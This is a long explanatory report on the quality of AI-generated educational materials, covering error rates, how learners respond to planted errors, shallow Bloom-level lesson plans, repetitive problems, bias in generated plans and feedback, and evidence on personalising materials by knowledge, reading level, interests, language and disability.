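The two rates measure different things. A message that asks a pupil what she would do first can hardly be factually wrong, but it might well confuse her, and only the statistics study would count that as an error. School mathematics is also easier than university statistics, and a tutor watching a live chat may miss a mistake that a researcher would find later. A school choosing software should ask what each supplier counted as an error before comparing their error rates.

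Feedback can be harder to get right outside mathematics, where fewer answers can be calculated. The University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* (2025) reports that the chatbot kept giving inaccurate and misleading feedback.

### Multiple-choice questions in medicine

Medical schools use large numbers of multiple-choice questions, and their teachers have tested AI-generated ones more thoroughly than most teachers have. Such a question can be wrong even if every statement in it is true, because exactly one option has to be the best answer.

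In *Prompting the Question*, Lopiano, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 4.0, an older model, in 2024 and 2025 by asking it for 510 questions on anatomy and embryology. They gave it no source material, as a student revising alone might do. Two anatomy teachers judged 80% of the first 300 questions accurate, ranging from 90% for muscles and bones to 66% for the heart and blood vessels. Most of the faulty questions had more than one right answer. One asked which embryonic structure gives rise to the limb bones and offered both "lateral plate mesoderm" and "somatic mesoderm", either of which a good student could defend.

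Fewer than 8% of those 300 questions required students to apply what they knew to a case, so the researchers rewrote their prompts to ask for harder questions with detailed patient histories. The share that required application rose to 41%, but accuracy fell to 70.5%.

*Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models in March 2026. Each model wrote 60 questions in Chinese about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Two retina specialists rated the questions without knowing which model had written them.

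| Model | Answer key correct | Usable without changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 97% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 80% |
| Doubao | 92% | 80% |

The two studies cannot be compared directly because their prompts differed. Lopiano and colleagues mostly used one-sentence prompts, while Qin and colleagues specified the exact point to test, the difficulty, the thinking required and the rules for writing good options. Better prompts may account for some of the improvement. Even with detailed instructions, the three Chinese models gave wrong answer keys for 12 of their 180 questions.

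GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 produced no wrong answer keys, but one in eight of GPT-5.4's questions and one in ten of Gemini's needed minor revision. The specialists rated most of the models lower on their wrong options than on medical accuracy. A wrong option has to attract students who have misunderstood something without being defensible as correct, and newer models are still worse at writing such options than at getting the facts right.

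Comparisons with human question-writers are less settled. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, a systematic review from January 2026, concludes that ChatGPT 4's questions may be about as good as human ones and ChatGPT 3.5's may be worse, but rates the certainty of all this evidence as very low. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* reports a blind test with 48 questions on medical imaging. Generated and human-written questions were about equally difficult and separated strong from weak candidates about equally well. However, experts had already reviewed the generated questions and had to prompt the model again for 2 of the 24 topics.

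A set of correct questions can also mislead by what it leaves out. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a November 2026 review, describes a comparison of 13 models that wrote urology materials. All of them covered some key concepts too heavily or omitted others, and checking the questions one at a time would not reveal these problems.

All these rates are for text. Pardos and Bhandari excluded every problem that depended on a figure, because ChatGPT could not then read images, and Qin and colleagues told the models not to rely on pictures. A teacher cannot assume that a generated, labelled diagram of the eye will be as accurate as generated questions about it.

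### How errors add up on a worksheet

Even if few items are wrong, many worksheets can contain an error. If 2% of items are wrong and a worksheet has 20 items, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. The other 33% or so of worksheets would contain at least one error.

| Items wrong | 20-item worksheets with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 7% | 77% |
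| 32% | more than 99% |

The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, but they often cluster, as they did in Codex's explanations. A worksheet on a topic the model handles poorly may have six errors and the next five worksheets none. For the same overall error rate, clustering leaves more worksheets free of errors but raises the average number of errors in the rest.

Individualised worksheets spread errors across the class, which can make each error harder to catch. If thirty children share one worksheet, the teacher can expect 0.4 errors on it, and all thirty will see any error it contains. If each child has a different worksheet, the class receives 600 items, of which about 12 will be wrong. On average, each child sees the same number of errors either way. But any of the thirty children could notice an error on the shared sheet, and the teacher can correct it once on the board,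 while an error on an individual sheet may be seen by only one child.

Low error rates are also hard to confirm. GPT-5.4's perfect score on 60 questions is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%. At that rate, 71% of 20-item worksheets would contain at least one error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, a reviewer would have to check about 150 randomly chosen items and find no errors, and for a rate below 0.1%, about 3,000. Few published studies of generated materials are that large, so claims that a model hardly ever makes mistakes are usually stronger than the evidence supports.

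### Do learners notice, and do they learn less?

An error that students notice may do little harm, so researchers have planted errors to study their effects. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for an online introductory statistics course and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the course topics. The 177 participants also had an online textbook and could search the web. Every response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it well.

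Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

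Many participants checked a response only if it conflicted with something they already knew, which doesn't help beginners. Others trusted the chatbot's knowledge over their own. Participants who trusted it less reported more of its errors, while non-native English speakers and people who had seldom used chatbots reported fewer. Students who are new to English might therefore be among the least likely to report mistakes in their worksheets. Errors lowered practice scores more for women and for people with little prior knowledge.

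Two other experiments found much less harm. *Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4's explanations of high school mathematics problems. Some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. On a later test without help, people who had practised with the faulty explanations did worse than those who had seen correct ones, but better than those who had seen only the right answers. The Decoder reports that nearly 1,200 people took part in the research.

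In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group got no feedback. In the other three, none, half or all of the AI feedback contained errors. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly more than those who got no feedback, as did learners whose feedback was always right. The group whose feedback was always wrong also spent longer on the problems and felt more confused. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong and so thought harder about the mathematics.

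The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no such clear gain. If that pattern is real, unreliable feedback may be worse than consistently bad feedback, because a learner who has just received three good explanations has little reason to doubt the fourth. The study did not establish this, and its conditions differ from ordinary use. At an error rate of 1% or 2%, a student could complete several worksheets before meeting a mistake, and would by then have good reason to trust the next worksheet.

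The type of error probably explains much of the disagreement between the experiments. Someone who reads a worked solution with a multiplication mistake can still learn the method from it. Li and colleagues planted false statements about the ideas themselves, and a learner who believes one of those will get every problem that depends on it wrong. Their figures also come from practice problems that people worked on while using the faulty chatbot, so some may have copied its mistakes without retaining them for long. Kumar and colleagues tested people once they no longer had help. Li and colleagues also did not assign people to groups entirely at random, so differences between the groups may have widened the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

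Most of these participants were adults, and all of the experiments were short, so they do not show what happens when a child is wrongly taught to add the denominators of fractions and returns to the topic months later.

Students who do notice mistakes tend to forgive them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students worked with tutors they believed were either human or AI. They reported mistakes equally often in both cases and usually explained them away or played them down, especially if the tutor admitted the mistake and corrected it. One student's AI tutor accepted an answer that said the opposite of the right one. The student, who found out only when the tutor then showed model answers, called such a mistake "expected".

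Errors are also easy to blame for harm that has other causes. KQED describes an earlier trial in which school students who practised mathematics with ChatGPT did no better on a later test than classmates who practised alone, even when they used a version designed to act as a tutor. The chatbot answered only about half of the problems correctly. But students often just asked it for the answer, and the researchers thought this held back their learning more than the chatbot's mistakes did.

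Students are safest from an error when something else contradicts it, such as a correct answer key, a textbook they read, or what they learned earlier. Based on her team's results, Tiffany Li suggests that teachers could keep chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introduce them later in the course, when students are preparing for a test and know enough to question a chatbot's answers.

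## Are correct materials also good teaching materials?

A worksheet can be free of errors and still teach badly. If all twenty problems ask for the sum of two fractions, a child who adds the denominators can make the same mistake twenty times without seeing why it is wrong. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that, unless asked for something else, AI models tend to write lesson plans focused on recall and mathematics problems focused on routine calculation. Human-written materials often have the same weakness, but usually to a lesser degree in studies that compare the two directly.

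### What experts look for

Experts judging a lesson plan usually look first at its aims. "Understand fractions" is too vague to teach or test, whereas "add two fractions when one denominator is a multiple of the other" makes clear what the children should practise and how the teacher can check whether they have learned it. The sequence matters too, because children need to know how to turn 1/4 into 2/8 before a sum requires it. Experts also consider how much thinking the tasks demand, how the lesson handles common misconceptions, and whether it matches the official standard for what students should learn at that age.

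*ELMES* (2025), a framework for testing language models on teaching tasks, turns several of these into scoring criteria. One is whether a plan builds from basic knowledge to harder thinking. Another is whether it sets up a "cognitive conflict", such as a surprising result that exposes a wrong idea, and then guides students to resolve it. If some children believe that 1/4 + 3/8 = 4/12, the teacher could ask them to compare 4/12 with 3/8. Since 4/12 is smaller, their answer would mean that Maya and Leo together ate less pizza than Leo ate alone. Seeing this gives a child a reason to give up the rule, which marking the answer wrong does not.

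### Twenty indicators and their weights

Which criteria should count most? *Evaluating the Quality of AI-Generated Digital Educational Resources for University Teaching* (2025) describes an attempt to settle this by expert consensus. The researchers worked in three stages:

1. They collected possible indicators of quality from 54 published papers.
2. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds, so that nobody defers to a senior colleague. Fifteen teachers from four Chinese universities rated the indicators and suggested changes, and the researchers revised the list and sent it round again. Twenty indicators in four dimensions remained.
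3. They used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which turns comparisons into weights. The same experts compared the dimensions and indicators two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important).

Suppose an expert considers content three times as important as expression, expression twice as important as the user's experience, and content six times as important as the user's experience. Her answers are consistent and give weights of 6/9 for content, 2/9 for expression and 1/9 for the user's experience. If she had said content was only twice as important as the user's experience, her answers would have conflicted. The method measures how much an expert's answers conflict, and the researchers accepted only sets of answers whose conflict fell below a fixed limit.

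| Dimension | Weight | Some of its indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.503 | Authenticity, accuracy, relevance |
| Expression | 0.257 | Fair treatment of different values, comprehensibility, logic |
| User | 0.137 | Achievement of learning goals, ease of access |
| Technical | 0.109 | Conciseness, stability, security |

Authenticity and accuracy together have a weight of 0.282, about twice that of the whole user dimension. A resource that scored zero on the user dimension, and so did not help students reach their goals, could still earn about 86% of the marks. None of the twenty indicators specifically covers misconceptions or the level of thinking a task demands. A few, such as computational power, describe the software and would be hard to judge from a handout.

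The weights reflect what fifteen people thought was important, which may differ from what helps students learn. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether the index is reliable or valid. A reviewer could use it as a reminder of what to look at, but its total score would be a poor guide to whether a lesson teaches well.

### Lesson plans that stop at recall

Researchers often judge the demands of a lesson by Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts tasks into six levels of thinking: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. "List the bands of the electromagnetic spectrum" is an aim at the lowest level, remember. A teacher could raise it to the evaluate level by having students choose the best band for finding a person in a smoke-filled building and justify their choice. The higher aim isn't always better, since students must know the bands before they can choose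 one, but it is a problem if lesson after lesson asks only for recall.

Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, asked five chatbots for a one-hour high school physics lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum. Each received three prompts with much the same information, arranged in three popular templates. Software took the main verb of each learning aim, looked up its Bloom level in a list of more than 250 verbs, and averaged the levels on a scale from 1 to 6. The averages ranged from 1.58 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 2.29 for GPT-5. No aim in the 15 plans reached the create level, although more than a quarter of the aims from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were at the analyse level.

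Liu found no factual errors in the plans, only omissions, such as a missing value for the speed of light. However, the plans were mostly undemanding and matched American science standards only loosely. The models' average alignment scores were between 0.06 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, where Liu treats anything below 0.20 as weak, though the prompts had not mentioned any standards.

The study is small and covers a single topic, and no teacher rated the plans. Verbs are also an unreliable guide to how much thinking a task requires, because "explain" can mean reciting a definition or working out something new. A plan with a modest stated aim may still contain a demanding activity.

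Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025), in *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, avoided some of these problems by reading the activities themselves. In August 2024, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot write 310 lesson plans, containing 2,230 activities, for the 53 standards in Massachusetts' eighth-grade civics course. If an activity told students to "analyze" something but only required them to explain it, the researchers counted it as understanding.

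| Bloom level | Aims in Liu's physics plans | Activities in Trust and colleagues' civics plans |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 42% | 45% |
| Understand | 34% | 21% |
| Apply | 7% | 24% |
| Analyse | 14% | 4% |
| Evaluate | 3% | 1% |
| Create | 0% | 4% |

The more demanding civics activities were often outside the lesson. In Gemini's plans, 85% of the extension activities reached the top three levels, compared with 9% of the in-class activities. Students who never get to the extension work would miss most of the hard thinking.

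The plans were also narrow in content. Trust and colleagues found that 94% of the activities included nothing about the histories or experiences of marginalised groups. Many individual activities don't need such content, but some gaps are hard to defend. ChatGPT's lesson plan on civil rights and equal protection for race, gender and disability did not mention the Americans with Disabilities Act.

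These models are now old, and the coding was strict. For example, a debate on a civil rights issue counted only as applying knowledge, because the teacher assigned the issue. The researchers also did not code any teacher-written plans in the same way, and undemanding tasks were common in the human-written lessons that Polikoff and Dean studied. A fairer comparison would have experts rate both kinds of plan without knowing which was which, as panels did in trials in England.

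### Exercises in a programming course

Aydemir and Kır (2025), in *Assessment of Learner Engagement and Expert Evaluations*, studied exercises that students used in an online course on mobile app programming at a Turkish university. For three weeks, a commercial tool called Nolej generated the exercises from about 2,000 words of course notes a week. Ten experts then judged whether each question was appropriate in content, clarity and relevance.

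About 85% of the ratings for multiple-choice and true-false questions were positive, compared with only 62% for fill-in-the-blank questions. Multiple-choice questions were rated highest on content (90%) and lowest on relevance (81%). The tool was working from the course notes, so grounding evidently does not guarantee that a question is relevant.

The experts did not rate the instructor's own exercises, but the course software recorded how students used both kinds. Students opened the instructor's exercises about once per completion and the generated exercises about twice per completion. Aydemir and Kır suggest that the generated exercises may have been less clear or less motivating. However, more students got full marks on all three generated sets than on all three of the instructor's. Students may have learned more by the time they reached the generated sets, or those sets may have been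 easier.

The study cannot separate these explanations from the effects of timing. The instructor's exercises came first, students had been able to see them beforehand, and activity peaked in the week when the format was new. Only 44 of the 69 students on the course took part.

### Many problems, few kinds of problem

A teacher who reads one generated worksheet cannot tell how closely it resembles the others. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* compared problems from six models with 1,477 from Illustrative Mathematics, a respected American curriculum, covering the same 20 units. It found that 81% of the models' problems asked students to compute something, such as the value of x in an equation, compared with about 49% of the human-written problems.

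Two other kinds of problem had almost disappeared, each making up fewer than 1% of the generated problems. One kind has students analyse someone's reasoning, for example: *Maya says that 1/4 + 3/8 = 4/12. What has she done wrong?* The other has them connect representations, such as an equation and its graph. Problems like Maya's deal directly with misconceptions, so their absence matters more than their small number in a textbook might suggest.

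The models' feedback on essays was also narrow. Direct corrections appeared in 56% of their comments, compared with 25% of experienced teachers' comments. The models' comments less often prompted students to connect their ideas or evaluate their own writing.

More accurate models did not write more varied problems. One measure of repetition scores texts from 0 to 1 by the short word sequences they share. Human-written problems on the same unit averaged 0.39, those from the small Llama-3.1-8B 0.77, and those from the much more accurate GPT-5.2 0.85. The researchers think that models learn the most common routines of human teaching, and that later training may make typical answers even more likely. The scores probably overstate the repetition a teacher would see, because the models wrote one problem per request. A teacher who asks for twenty problems at once should get fewer near-copies.

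Lesson plans can also repeat the same structure. Trust and colleagues found that the chatbots used much the same sequence for the branches of government as for political protest. In 15 plans, Gemini suggested that students invent and analyse a hypothetical scenario. Any one of those plans might be fine, but a class taught from them all year would keep getting the same lesson with a new topic.

### Bias that a single document hides

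Some bias is visible on the page, like the remark about Maya's weight in the invented exercise. Education Week (2025) reports that AI teaching assistants tested by Common Sense Media produced activities based on harmful stereotypes and sanitised versions of history. Common Sense Media tested products from Google, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool, and its *AI Teacher Assistants Need Better Safety Measures* (2025) rates the whole category a moderate risk.

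Other bias is visible only when someone compares many outputs. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes how Common Sense Media's researchers asked Gemini and MagicSchool for plans to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They made the same request 50 times with names that suggested a white student and 50 times with names that suggested a Black student. The plans for the Black-sounding names were more punitive overall. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to Annie's aggression but "immediate" responses to Lakeesha's. A teacher who saw only Lakeesha's plan would have had little reason to object.

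Both companies said they could not reproduce the results, but Google turned off the shortcut that invited teachers to request such plans while it did more testing.

Feedback can vary with the student in a similar way. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays, changing only a sentence about the writer. When that sentence gave the student's race, or described the student as learning English or having a learning disability, the comments often contained more praise and less substantive criticism, which left students with less guidance for improving their writing. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

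Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, tested how four models explained mathematics and science problems to invented Indian and American students. Explanations for the most and least privileged profiles differed in reading level by up to 2.55 school grades, and family income made a difference in all four models. Simpler wording is not necessarily worse, and a student schooled in Hindi might welcome shorter English sentences, but a model cannot judge from a low income whether a student can follow a proof.

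MagicSchool instructs teachers not to enter students' names, which removes one trigger for bias. Other details are harder to leave out. A teacher who wants a text adapted for a student with a disability has to mention the disability, and may then get work that is easier than the student needs.

In *Detecting Gender Stereotypes in Scratch Programming Tutorials* (2025), educators found more pronounced gender stereotypes in existing tutorials for Scratch, a programming language for children, than in AI-generated ones. The researchers warn that the stereotypes in the generated tutorials were subtler and might be harder to detect.

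### Do better prompts and better models help?

One objection is that these results reflect the researchers' broad prompts. Trust and colleagues typed only "Write a lesson plan for" and the name of the standard, because most of the ten history teachers they had consulted wrote similarly broad prompts. Asking for a "highly interactive" plan reduced the share of Gemini's activities at the remember level from 61% to 43%, but it did not produce more activities at the top three levels.

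Rearranging the same request has even less effect. Liu's three templates gave average Bloom levels between 1.97 and 2.06. Liu advises teachers to ask explicitly for at least one aim at the analyse level and one at the create level, but did not test this advice.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Creation*, compared two ways of prompting six models, most of them small, to write questions. One prompt named the topic and Bloom level, while the other gave a sample question from which the model had to work them out. Naming them raised the share of computer science questions at the intended level from 40% to 58% for Qwen2.5-7B, the best performer. Four other models also improved, and one got slightly worse.

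When the models missed the level, they were at least two levels too high more than half the time. So models seem to write recall questions by default, but to be capable of writing harder ones. A question that is too hard can also be bad, especially for a student who is still learning the basic facts.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because software assigned the Bloom levels. When Wang and colleagues compared its labels with experts' labels on a set of social science questions, they matched only 47% of the time. Similar caution applies to Liu's automatic scores.

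Prompts can make problems more varied, at least on the surface. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* tested a prompt that asked for 20 diverse problems at once. By one measure of meaning, Gemini 3.5 Flash's problems then differed from one another as much as the human-written ones did, but part of the new variety was in the numbers used in the problems. Across the models, the share of compute problems fell from 81% to 64%, but problems about analysing reasoning or connecting representations stayed as rare as before. Training two small models further on human-written problems did not make them more common either.

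Neither of those prompts specified which kinds of problem to write. A teacher who asks for a problem about a classmate's mistake will probably get one more often than if she leaves the choice to the model. She can also have the model build a lesson in stages. *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025) recommends this approach after human evaluators judged generated lessons for training tutors, though many of the academic references in those lessons were still unreliable.

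A good prompt for one lesson does not produce a good course. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* warns that lessons generated separately can break up the sequence of a well-designed curriculum, and advises teachers to upload their existing plans and build on them. It also cautions that new teachers may lack the experience to judge what the tools produce. New teachers may also not know to request exercises like the problem about the classmate's mistake.

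## Can AI fit materials to an individual learner?

A well-designed exercise can still be wrong for a particular child. A fractions problem about pizza is too easy for a boy who mastered fractions last year, and may be too hard to read for a girl who started learning English in September. A language model can rewrite the problem for either child in seconds, but it needs different information about each, and the rewritten versions go wrong in different ways.

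| What varies | What the system must know | What it changes | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Which skills the student has | Difficulty and order of exercises | It mistakes typing slips for misunderstanding |
| Reading level | How hard a text the student can follow | Words, sentences and length | The text is still too hard, or loses its reasoning |
| Interests | What the student likes, in some detail | The setting of a problem | The setting is unrealistic or spoils the mathematics |
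| Language | Which languages the student reads, and which the exam uses | Every sentence | Technical terms are wrong |
| Disability | How the student reads, hears and responds | The format, such as captions or picture descriptions | Descriptions are missing or give away the answer |

### Prior knowledge: choosing the next problem

Some of the best evidence that adapting materials helps comes from a trial in which no student received specially written text. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, report on a five-month Python course for students at ten high schools in Taipei. All 770 students in the analysis had the same lectures, the same GPT-4o tutor and the same bank of practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, software chose the difficulty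 of each problem like this:

1. It starts with a range of guesses about how well the student can do now, how fast she learns and how good she could become. A survey and her work on earlier modules inform the guesses.
2. After each problem, a language model counts her serious attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fix a typo or the spacing. The software then gives more weight to the guesses that fit her record.
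3. It simulates many possible sequences of easy, medium, hard and very hard problems, finds the one with the best predicted result, and gives her the first problem in it. Then it repeats the process.

Counting serious attempts matters because students had to keep trying until their program worked. Every finished problem therefore had a correct answer, but few students got it right on the first try, often because of a punctuation mistake. In older software that records only whether the first answer was right, hardly anyone would have appeared to be learning.

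The adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher on a final written exam taken without AI or any other digital device. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) found in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* that an earlier adaptive system for teaching children about volume also helped the weakest students most.

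The two groups in Taipei completed about the same number of problems. Chung and colleagues think the adaptive order worked by keeping students engaged, since students in the adaptive group spent longer on the platform and asked the tutor for explanations more often than for answers. The trial did not randomise engagement, though, so this explanation is less certain than the exam result.

### Reading level: shorter sentences, same difficulty

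Language models often miss the intended reading level when they rewrite a text for a weaker reader. Education Week (2026) describes a 2025 test of six models, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and Diffit, a tool made for teachers. When the researchers asked for passages at a given school grade, the models consistently wrote above it. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, tested its own products and confirmed that the grade level of their output varies, and that science texts for younger children are the hardest to get right.

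A text can also score at the right reading level without becoming easier to understand. Common readability measures are based mainly on sentence length and word familiarity. A model can lower the score of "The ice melted because the lamp warmed it" by rewriting it as "The lamp was warm. The ice melted." The sentences are shorter, but the reader now has to work out that the lamp melted the ice, which was the point of the lesson.

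The reading researcher Shanahan (2026), in *AI and Reading Comprehension*, doubts that using AI to adjust a text's reading level helps students, and says the few existing studies mostly show that the texts score as easier to read, not that readers understand them better. In one of the larger experiments, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Those who read the simplified texts scored 3.9 percentage points higher on comprehension questions. The benefit was real but small, and the texts were much harder than most school reading.

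In *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, Murphy Odo (2025) found that AI-simplified texts did not benefit second-language readers once the analysis accounted for their familiarity with the topic. Texts simplified by human experts did no better. A pupil who knows nothing about volcanoes may therefore gain more from a five-minute introduction to them than from shorter sentences.

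Levelling can also hold children back in the long term if it becomes routine, because a child who gets only easy texts has little chance to practise on hard ones. A teacher writing in EdSurge, an education news site, calls levelled texts a shortcut that AI makes too easy to take. Teachers can reduce this risk by using the simpler version to prepare students for the original instead of replacing it.

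### Interests: Minecraft for a lesson on circles

Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University was rewriting math problems to match students' interests long before chatbots could. She told Education Week (2012) that she saw no reason the approach shouldn't work in classrooms, apart from the logistics of producing different versions of each problem. Language models have made those versions easy to produce, but her recent research shows that some difficulties remain.

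The best-known example comes from Aniefuna's article about that research, *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* A chatbot suggested the video game Minecraft for a lesson on circles, radius and diameter. Minecraft is popular with children, but its world is made of square blocks. Players can build shapes that look round from a distance, which makes the suggestion worse for this lesson. A student who measured along the block edges all the way around such a shape and divided by its width would get 4, instead of the roughly 3.14 the lesson is supposed to show.

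*Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the article, followed seven American teachers who used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, to rewrite problems from their seventh-grade mathematics curriculum around topics such as sport or food. The teachers had two hours of training beforehand and explained their decisions to researchers as they worked. They gave the resulting 143 problems to their classes, 521 students in all, and used the students' comments when writing a second set.

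The teachers rarely accepted the first draft, sending almost three further prompts per problem on average. They were often correcting details that can be unrealistic or unsuitable even when the math is sound. One told ChatGPT that "you cannot have half a coin". Another asked it to change a problem about a plane into one about a car, and then had to ask for a driver who obeyed the speed limit. Teachers also objected to a story that tracked someone's weight and to celebrities with a bad reputation. When they didn't know enough about a topic, some asked ChatGPT, for instance whether esports has an app. This saves time, but it means relying on the model for the knowledge needed to check its work.

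Each problem took about four minutes. One alternative version of a ten-problem assignment would therefore take 40 minutes, and the researchers soon gave up their plan to make four. Writing a separate assignment for each of thirty students would take 20 hours.

Even after this work, students rated the problems about 2.5 out of 5 for interest on average. Many wanted a particular game or singer, not "video games" or "music". According to EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom*, a problem about one game worked better than one about games in general. But a specific reference also puts off students who dislike it. *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with eight teachers, reports 83 comments from students who liked the topic of a problem and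 160 from students who didn't. One student was happy to get a problem about Taylor Swift while listening to her, and another couldn't stand her music. A third objected to the whole idea: "I don't want to like math, this feels awful."

In the follow-up system, four AI checkers reviewed each problem's mathematics, realism, reading level and suitability for the age group before the teacher saw it. Teachers accepted 166 of the 212 problems without changes and reported no mathematical errors in the final versions. However, one problem about circles had become a general problem about proportions, and the teacher had to ask for the circles to be put back. The answer may well have been correct, but students would not have practised working with circles.

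It is uncertain whether fitting materials to students' interests helps them learn. Walkington and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies and found that matching tasks to interests improves both interest and learning. Much of that research predates AI, and the results vary with how well the problems reflect the way people use numbers. Klein (2026), in *‘Personalized’ Learning in Math Has Proved Elusive and Overhyped*, reports a less encouraging result from Khan Academy, a large provider of free online lessons. Its AI tutor used to work students' hobbies into explanations, such as counting stitches to introduce algebra to a knitter, but Khan Academy dropped the feature after seeing no clear improvement in progress or engagement. The tailored replies also took longer to arrive, and many students gave up if they had to wait more than five seconds.

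### Language and disability

Translation can make a whole lesson available to a child for the first time, so even an imperfect version may be worth having. The quality depends heavily on the language. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) used a language model to check summaries that Google Translate had put into many languages. Fewer than 2.5% of the summaries in each language had major errors, though the rates for Georgian and Khmer were relatively high. The model may have missed some errors.

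Language models perform far worse with languages that have less written text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested them on translation into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. The models often made up the content. In many cases, they invented the entire output for a set of medical conversations, and some of the invented text was racist or violent.

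Technical terms cause errors even when the rest of a translation reads well. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. For an explanatory work, 87% of the translations had no critical errors, compared with 43% for a work on drugs that nobody had translated before. School science texts also mix ordinary sentences with a few technical terms that are essential to the lesson. None of these three studies tested school materials, so their error rates may not apply to worksheets, but the findings suggest that a reviewer with little time should start with the technical terms.

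In Kamaghe's Tanzanian study, people could check the generated materials against the curriculum and the needs of Kiswahili speakers. But a teacher in Leeds who has a worksheet translated into Dari for one new pupil probably can't read the translation to check it.

Many disabled students need the same content in another form, which is different from making it easier. Suppose a question shows a picture of a pizza and asks what fraction is left. A blind pupil needs a description of the picture. Describing it as "a pizza" makes the question impossible to answer, while "three eighths of a pizza" gives away the answer. "A pizza cut into eight equal slices, with three slices left" lets the pupil do the same thinking as everyone else. To write a description like this, a model has to account for what the question tests as well as what the picture shows.

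A model told only that a student has a disability may change the wrong thing, as with the softened essay feedback in Tan and colleagues' study. Telling the model what the student needs, such as "describe every image and keep the task unchanged", is safer than giving it a diagnosis. Evidence about results is scarce. Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 strong studies of AI in education in November 2026 and say it remains substantially uncertain which students benefit most and which are harmed.

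### Rewriting a chapter or choosing from a stock

Learn Your Way, an experimental system from Google, rewrites a textbook chapter to match the school grade and interests a student enters. It breaks the text into short sections with quizzes and feedback, and also offers the chapter as slides, a narrated video, a recorded conversation or a mind map.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 high school students from the Chicago area to learn about the adolescent brain from Learn Your Way or from the original chapter in a PDF reader. The students had up to 40 minutes, and 58 of them took a second test three to seven days later.

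| | Learn Your Way | Textbook chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards (out of 12) | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Test 3 to 7 days later (out of 6) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Average time spent learning | 31 minutes | 22 minutes |

The scores are promising, but they don't show that personalisation caused the gain. Everyone in the Learn Your Way group used the quizzes, and being quizzed on a text is a well-established way to remember it. The group also spent nine minutes longer on the chapter. Heldreth and colleagues found no significant link between time and scores, but with 30 students in each group they could easily have missed one. They also tested only for an advantage for Learn Your Way. Testing for a difference in either direction would have put both results just short of the usual threshold for significance.

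The researchers left out students who needed special arrangements for tests, along with very weak and very strong readers. These students are among those a standard chapter is likely to suit least. Google's own account of the system, *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), leaves open which component contributes most. A third group that used the same quizzes and formats, but with the same chapter for everyone, could have helped to answer that.

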